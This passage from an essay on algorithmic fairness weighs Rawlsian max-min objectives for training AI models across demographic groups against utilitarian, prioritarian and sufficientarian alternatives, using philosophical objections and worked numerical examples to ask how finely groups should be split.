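Here R_u(π) is the average reward that group u's reward model gives to π's answers. D measures how far π has moved from the original model, π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving.

This objective requires comparing rewards between groups, which is difficult because comparisons of answers show only which one a group prefers and how strongly. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. Suppose group A's reward model gives two answers scores of 3 and 1, and group B's gives them 0 and 1. Max-min selects the second answer, whose lowest score is 1. Adding 2 to both of B's scores doesn't change B's preference, but max-min then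 selects the first answer, whose lowest score is 2. Each additional group adds another arbitrary constant, and a group whose scores happen to be low could dominate the training. Measuring each group's reward relative to the original model's answers would remove the constants, but one group's scores could still be on a larger scale than another's.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without separate reward models, so arbitrary constants have no effect. It gives more weight to groups with high losses, where the loss measures how poorly the model predicts a group's choices. But a group whose members often disagree will have a high loss under any model, so the problem of hard groups remains.

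Max-min training on rewards is closely related to a simpler method that maximises a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine models after training, shows that the max-min objective amounts to choosing the weights that minimise this sum. Any group whose reward is above the lowest therefore gets a weight of zero. If two of 20 groups tie for the lowest reward, the other 18 have no direct influence on the model, even if they contain almost all of its users. A developer can give them some influence by setting a minimum weight for each group, as Xie and colleagues did for sources of text.

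## Philosophical arguments about which groups should count

Rawls applied his principle to only a handful of broad social positions because he thought nobody could weigh the claims of every group. The main argument for protecting more groups is that an average over a large group can hide people who do badly. But the same argument applies again to each smaller group, and as groups shrink, max-min can justify ever larger losses for everyone else.

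### Relevant social positions

In section 16 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks whose point of view we should take when we judge a society. He notes that farmers include dairy farmers, wheat farmers and farmers working large tracts of land, "and so on for other occupations and groups indefinitely". A workable theory has to treat some positions as more basic than others, and he calls the more basic ones the relevant social positions.

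Relevant social positions, in Rawls's theory, are the starting places that a society's institutions give people from birth. Rawls leaves out other positions because he assumes that people mostly enter them by choice. Each person normally holds two relevant positions. One is equal citizenship, which everyone shares and which Rawls uses to judge rights and liberties. The other is a place in the distribution of income and wealth, where the difference principle focuses on the people at the bottom.

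For Rawls, narrower interests have to give way to the standpoints of equal citizens and the least advantaged. He considers free trade justified if it is desirable from either standpoint, even if it hurts people in a particular industry. He adds that no policy can protect everyone's interests at all times once we define positions more narrowly.

In Rawls's theory, race and sex become relevant positions if a society bases unequal rights on them. Rawls accepts that this adds positions and complicates his theory, but he expects that a just society would not ordinarily need them. Developers work in societies that may not be just, so his reasoning gives them some grounds for protecting groups defined by race and sex. It gives much less support to protecting every combination of recorded attributes.

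Rawls admits that any definition of the least advantaged, whether by occupation or by income, is somewhat arbitrary. In the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he calls the difference principle "a limited aggregative principle" because it uses the average prospects of this class. He denies that the principle is about the single worst-off individual, with averages used only for convenience. In the revised edition, he adds that the least advantaged are those with the worst luck in family and class origins, natural abilities, and fortune in later life. This resembles defining groups by combinations of three attributes, but Rawls protects only the group that is worst off in all three.

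*Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) observes that philosophers generally interpret the difference principle as leximin, although Rawls meant it to give priority to the total or average benefit of a larger group. His version is hard to make consistent because several plausible definitions of that group either come close to leximin or produce circular rankings, in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A. Defining the group as everyone below a certain cutoff leaves more room for averaging.

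Max-min training also averages within groups. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes it as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. The number of groups therefore determines how much of the objective is utilitarian. With a single group, the objective is entirely utilitarian. Splitting a group gives the worse-off side absolute priority in some trade-offs between people that averaging would otherwise settle.

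### Institutions and single decisions

Rawls's difference principle is meant for society's basic structure, so he does not apply it to each decision separately. *Transparency as design publicity* explains that he judges economic institutions as a whole, including taxation, by what the worst-off groups can expect from them.

Philosophers disagree about whether the basic structure, the set of institutions Rawls's principles govern, includes companies that run AI systems. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only legally coercive institutions, while others include private corporations if their influence is profound enough. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that egalitarian norms apply to AI in some contexts and require particular attention to the worst off. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) takes a middle position, arguing that Rawls's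 account should not govern every algorithmic decision, but that companies also shape society and should share its concern for the worst off. All of these views give more reason to use a Rawlsian objective in a system that sets welfare payments than in one that identifies birds.

Choosing the groups is a further difficulty. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) conclude that the usual definitions of algorithmic fairness are fundamentally different from Rawls's "veil of ignorance". The usual definitions start from groups such as races or genders, while in Rawls's thought experiment people choose the rules of a society before they know their place in it.

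Even if a max-min objective suits each system, the systems together may not satisfy the difference principle. Franke (2024) raised this problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, and the online essay *Towards Just AI Systems* illustrates it with two rounds of scholarships. In round one, a committee can give Dana 2 units and Eli 5, or give both 2. In round two, it can give Dana 6 and Eli 2, or give both 2. The essay argues that the difference principle requires equal awards in each round, because the extra money doesn't help the worse-off student. Each student then gets 4 in total, whereas the unequal awards would have given Dana 8 and Eli 7.

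The example depends on how the committee breaks ties. The worse-off student gets 2 under either option, so plain max-min ranks the options equally, while leximin selects the unequal awards. A small change makes the argument work against both rules. If the unequal awards are 1 for Dana and 6 for Eli in round one, and the reverse in round two, both rules select equal awards each time. Each student then gets a total of 4, although the unequal awards would have given each of them 7.

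The problem arises because a different student is worse off in each round. If one group were the worst off under every option in every decision, choosing the best option for it each time would also maximize its total. A broad group such as the poor may well be the worst off in many systems. With thousands of narrow groups, the worst-off group is more likely to differ from system to system, so finer groups probably make the aggregation problem worse.

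*Towards Just AI Systems* also argues that luck tends to even out over many decisions. It compares a risky lottery that pays 1, 2 or 5 units with a safe one that pays 1, 2 or 3. In both, the middle prize has a 60 percent chance and the others have 20 percent each. The worst prize is the same, but the risky lottery pays more on average. After ten independent draws, a person whose total is one standard deviation below average has about 19.7 units from the risky lottery, compared with 18 from the safe one.

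This result depends on how unlucky a person we consider. At two standard deviations below average, the safe lottery is better after ten draws, with 16 units against 15.4, and the risky one becomes better only after 14 draws. The draws also may not be independent. As the essay acknowledges, a bad credit score can hurt someone's chances of getting a job, and then bad luck accumulates.

Other fairness principles have the same problem as the difference principle. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, show that two fair distributions can be unfair when combined, and that the unfairness of two distributions can cancel out. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply to Franke, argues that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

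### Large losses for small gains

Max-min gives the worst off absolute priority, so a tiny gain for them outweighs any loss to others, as long as the loss does not make someone else the worst off. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) that max-min would apparently require medical procedures that keep a few people barely alive but reduce everyone else to poverty.

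The economist John Harsanyi made a similar objection in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In his example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months at most. The difference principle appears to require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thought that people behind a veil of ignorance should instead assume they have an equal chance of being anyone and choose the rule with the highest average utility.

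These objections become stronger as groups shrink. Suppose a model makes one decision about each of 10,000 people, and the worst-off group has 2,000 members. Lowering that group's error rate by one percentage point prevents 20 mistakes. Max-min can justify this even if it raises the error rate for the other 8,000 people by 10 points, which adds 800 mistakes, or 40 for each one prevented. If the worst-off group has only 20 members, the same changes in error rates add about 5,000 mistakes for each one prevented.

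Rawls replied in a 1974 article, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, that the maximin principle is for large institutions, not for small-scale cases such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi answered that basic moral principles should not change with the scale of the case. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also sets aside hard medical cases by assuming that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities are within the normal range, on the grounds that the first problem of justice concerns people who take a full part in society.

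Rawls also doubted that extreme trade-offs would arise in practice. He describes a condition called chain connection, under which whatever raises the prospects of the lowest position also raises those of every position in between. For example, if incentives for entrepreneurs help unskilled workers, they help semi-skilled workers too. He concedes that the condition may fail, and says that in that case the better off should not have a veto over benefits for the least favoured.

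These replies are reasonable for a society's economic system, where the least advantaged are a large class and their prospects depend on everyone else's work, but much less convincing for a single model with many small groups. Groups in a data set do not cooperate to produce accurate predictions for one another, and a small group may be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the other groups. When Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, for example, the worst group's large gain came with a 13-point drop in overall accuracy.

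Harsanyi also attacked maximin as a general rule for choices under uncertainty. Under maximin, someone with a dull job in New York would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash. Rawls agreed that the rule is usually a bad guide. He defended it only for choices where people cannot estimate the probabilities, have little to gain above the guaranteed minimum, and could otherwise face an intolerable outcome. Developers can usually estimate error rates, and few of their decisions are as important as choosing the basic rules of a society.

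### The case for smaller groups

Results for large groups can hide serious failures. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a model may be much worse for women of colour than its results for women and for people of colour suggest. Discrimination can also be specific to one group in one setting. Their examples include Hungarian Roma in the housing market, French people of Maghrebi descent in the job market, and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. A list with only "ethnic minority" and "majority" would miss these differences.

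Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object more generally to judging fairness by group averages. On the theory they discuss, fairness depends on each individual's chance of receiving a good, such as an accurate prediction. Equal accuracy for two groups does not equalise those chances. If a model is 90 percent accurate for both groups, everyone in one group might have a 90 percent chance of a correct prediction, while half the people in the other have a 100 percent chance and the rest 80 percent.

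Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that Rawls's principle should be justifiable to particular individuals instead of representative ones. Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, defend a very broad version of the principle for machine learning, in which a model is fair if it makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup in the data than for the others. They want to protect people with disadvantages that developers do not know about or cannot record, such as some disabilities. This fits Rawls's view that nobody deserves their luck in natural abilities or social origins, but it ignores his reasons for limiting the number of social positions. Their definition also compares subgroups with one another, so it is closer to requiring equal errors than to max-min.

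Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) note in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that most theories of justice are about how to distribute benefits among individuals, though Rawls's representative persons are an exception. No real system achieves the ideal distribution, so some people get less than they should. In their view, groups help developers check whether these shortfalls fall mainly on certain kinds of people, which is hard to see one person at a time. This is a good reason to measure results for many groups, but it does not require developers to give absolute priority to the worst-scoring group during training.

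### Where to stop splitting

The argument about hidden failures applies at every level of grouping. A model's average accuracy for women can hide poor results for older women, and its average for older women can hide poor results for those with a rare illness. The argument therefore supports dividing groups until each person is a separate group.

Himmelreich and colleagues note that when each group contains only one person, a single yes-or-no prediction gives that group an accuracy of either 0 or 1. Plain max-min then treats every model with at least one mistake as equally bad. Leximin selects the model with the fewest mistakes, which is the same model a utilitarian would choose by maximizing average accuracy. With probability forecasts, protecting every individual can instead lead to forecasts of 50 percent, which is no more helpful.

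A developer could instead protect each person's chance of a correct prediction, but that chance depends on how we describe the person. A model might be 90 percent accurate for women, 80 percent for women over 60 and 95 percent for women over 60 who live in cities. The data don't determine a single accuracy for a woman who fits all three descriptions. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* favours fairness to individuals but acknowledges that this approach can generalise poorly and be hard to measure.

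Considering people only one at a time is also morally controversial. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, discusses the view that an action's permissibility depends only on what it means for individual people. This view explains why we should save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches, but it does not readily explain why we should save the larger number when lives are at stake on both sides. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* shows that it is not easy to compromise by giving the worst off absolute priority in some cases and adding up benefits in others.

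So any stopping point short of individuals needs a separate justification. One option is to protect only groups above a minimum size or give small groups less weight, but Himmelreich and colleagues' objection to lower standards for minorities applies to both. They add that a group that is small in the data can be large in the population. They object similarly to Molina and Loiseau's rule, which allows severe discrimination as long as the expected number of victims stays below a set share of the population.

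A developer can also choose groups for social reasons, as Rawls did, by asking which characteristics people cannot change and which ones institutions have used to disadvantage them. This test would include Roma people but not users of a particular brand of phone, unless the phone is a sign of poverty. It keeps the list short without excluding small minorities. However, it relies on the developer's judgements about history and society, which others may dispute, and the developer may overlook a group that nobody has yet recognised as disadvantaged.

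The best place to stop adding groups may depend on what the list is for. A long list does little harm when a developer is looking for failures, provided that the developer confirms them on new data. In a training objective, any listed group can override all the others, so there should be a stronger reason for including each one.

### Four rules and a split group

How much depends on the list of groups varies with the moral rule. Four common rules are:

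- A utilitarian average counts each person's benefit equally.
- Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh them.
- A guaranteed minimum, which philosophers call sufficientarianism, requires that everyone have enough. Above that level, a developer can choose the highest average.
- Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst off.

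None of the four rules requires equality for its own sake. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes an algorithm that screens for a serious eye disease. Human graders detect 90 percent of cases, while the algorithm detects 97 percent in one ethnic group and 100 percent in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would forbid the algorithm because it creates an inequality. A prioritarian can accept it because the worse-off group also gains, and so can supporters of the other three rules.

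The rules conflict when helping one group harms another. Suppose half the people are in group A and half in group B. The developer then splits B into a large part, B1, and a small part, B2. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three made-up models.

| Model | A (50% of people) | B (50%) | B1 (40%) | B2 (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 80 | 85 | 60 | 85 |
| Q | 80 | 76 | 77 | 72 | 78 |
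| R | 86 | 78 | 80 | 70 | 82 |

Before the split, all four rules select P, which is the most accurate for both groups. After the split, they select three different models.

The utilitarian average still selects P, because splitting a group doesn't change anyone's result. Leximin switches to Q, whose worst group has an accuracy of 72 percent, although Q's overall accuracy is 7 points lower than P's. A guaranteed minimum of 70 percent rules out P and leaves Q and R, and R has the higher average. A minimum of 60 percent would still allow P.

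To apply a prioritarian rule, the developer could square each group's error rate, weight the result by the group's size and choose the model with the lowest total. Squaring makes high error rates count for more. The softer objective that Li and colleagues used for phones and other devices has the same form when q is 1. Before the split, P scores 250 and R scores 340. Afterwards, P scores 300 and R scores 348, so P remains the best, but by a smaller margin. Cubing the error rates gives more priority to the worse off and changes the choice to R.

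Prioritarianism is less sensitive to small groups than leximin because a group's size still matters, but someone has to decide how much extra weight to give the worse off. A guaranteed minimum requires a similar decision about how much is enough, and it may be impossible to reach if every available model performs poorly on some group.

Sometimes the right level is obvious. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when there are only 40 units. If everyone got four units, everyone would die. Max-min applied to units would still choose that division, because any other leaves someone with fewer than four. Giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. In most uses of machine learning, no such threshold separates an acceptable error rate from an unacceptable one, so developers have to defend the level they choose.
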